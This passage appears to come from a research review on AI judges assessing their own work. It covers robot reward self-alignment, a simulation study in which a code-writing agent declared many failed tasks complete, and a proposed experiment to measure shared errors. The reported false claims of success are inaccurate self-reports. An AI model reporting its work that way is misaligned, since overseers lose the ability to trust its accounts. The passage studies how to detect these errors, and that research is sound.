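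Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect of acting on advice from a judge that lacks the necessary information. A model's first answers satisfied 84 percent of the constraints in a set of instructions. After the model revised them on advice from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they satisfied 70 percent. The figure was 87 percent when the model was only told to revise its answers, and 90 percent when it was given a correct list of the faults. Self-alignment runs a similar risk, because it refits the reward to the judge's ranking even if the judge could not see how two attempts differed.

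Better evidence has also helped in robot experiments. In Lee, Seo and colleagues' *Fly-by-Code* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for a simulated flying robot with an arm, decided after each attempt whether the task was complete, and could revise the program up to ten times. In one condition, it could write a separate inspection program before deciding, for instance to fly the camera to a shelf and look at it. After one attempt, the robot's program reported that it had put two tools in their places, but the inspection showed both near the floor.

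The study's results make it possible to calculate both factors in the undetected-error formula. Each condition had 60 trials.

| What the agent had to go on | Trials that failed | Failures declared complete | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and a final camera image | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| The same, plus records and images from during the attempt | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Logs, a final image and its own inspection | 15 | 5 | 33% |

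The extra records helped the agent write better programs, but it still missed the same share of its failures. Only the inspections seem to have made it a better judge of its own work. The 33 percent is a rough figure because only 15 failures remained. The same model wrote and judged the programs in all three conditions, so a change of judge cannot explain the difference.

In another test, agents that could search the complete videos and logs freely but had no separate inspection stage generally did worse than agents that chose what to inspect. On a task with a cabinet, they succeeded at most half as often. On a task with an unknown weight limit, agents that could test a load before carrying it succeeded in all ten trials. Of the agents that had only the recordings, one succeeded in no trials and another in two, though one newer model did well.

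Lee and colleagues ran the inspections only in simulation, where a failed strength test causes no damage. Most reward training also takes place in simulation, so a judge in self-alignment could in principle run similar inspections, such as replaying a drawer attempt and measuring the force on the handle. But it would measure force only if it had identified force as relevant, and a model that left force out of the reward might also overlook it as a judge.

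### Measuring shared errors in robot rewards

None of these studies measures how often a language model overlooks a fault in a robot reward it wrote itself. The correlations come from text, and the robot experiments count false claims of success by agents that write programs, which is a different task from ranking attempts to correct a reward. Li and colleagues list independent checks of machine-written tasks as an open problem. They propose that people write checks for a sample of the tasks a system has accepted, to estimate how many it accepted wrongly.

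A similar experiment could measure the miss rate for rewards. Researchers would collect rewards that GPT-4 had written and people had confirmed to be faulty, then record pairs of attempts that each reward ranks in the wrong order. GPT-4 and a model from another developer would rank the same pairs, first from the usual line of text and then with more measurements. Each judge's miss rate would be the share of these pairs that it also ranked in the wrong order. The researchers would need to include sound rewards too, as in a test with planted errors.

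Studies would have to report results separately for each of the six kinds of undetected error, because using a different judge can help with only some of them. A single average would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers happened to collect.
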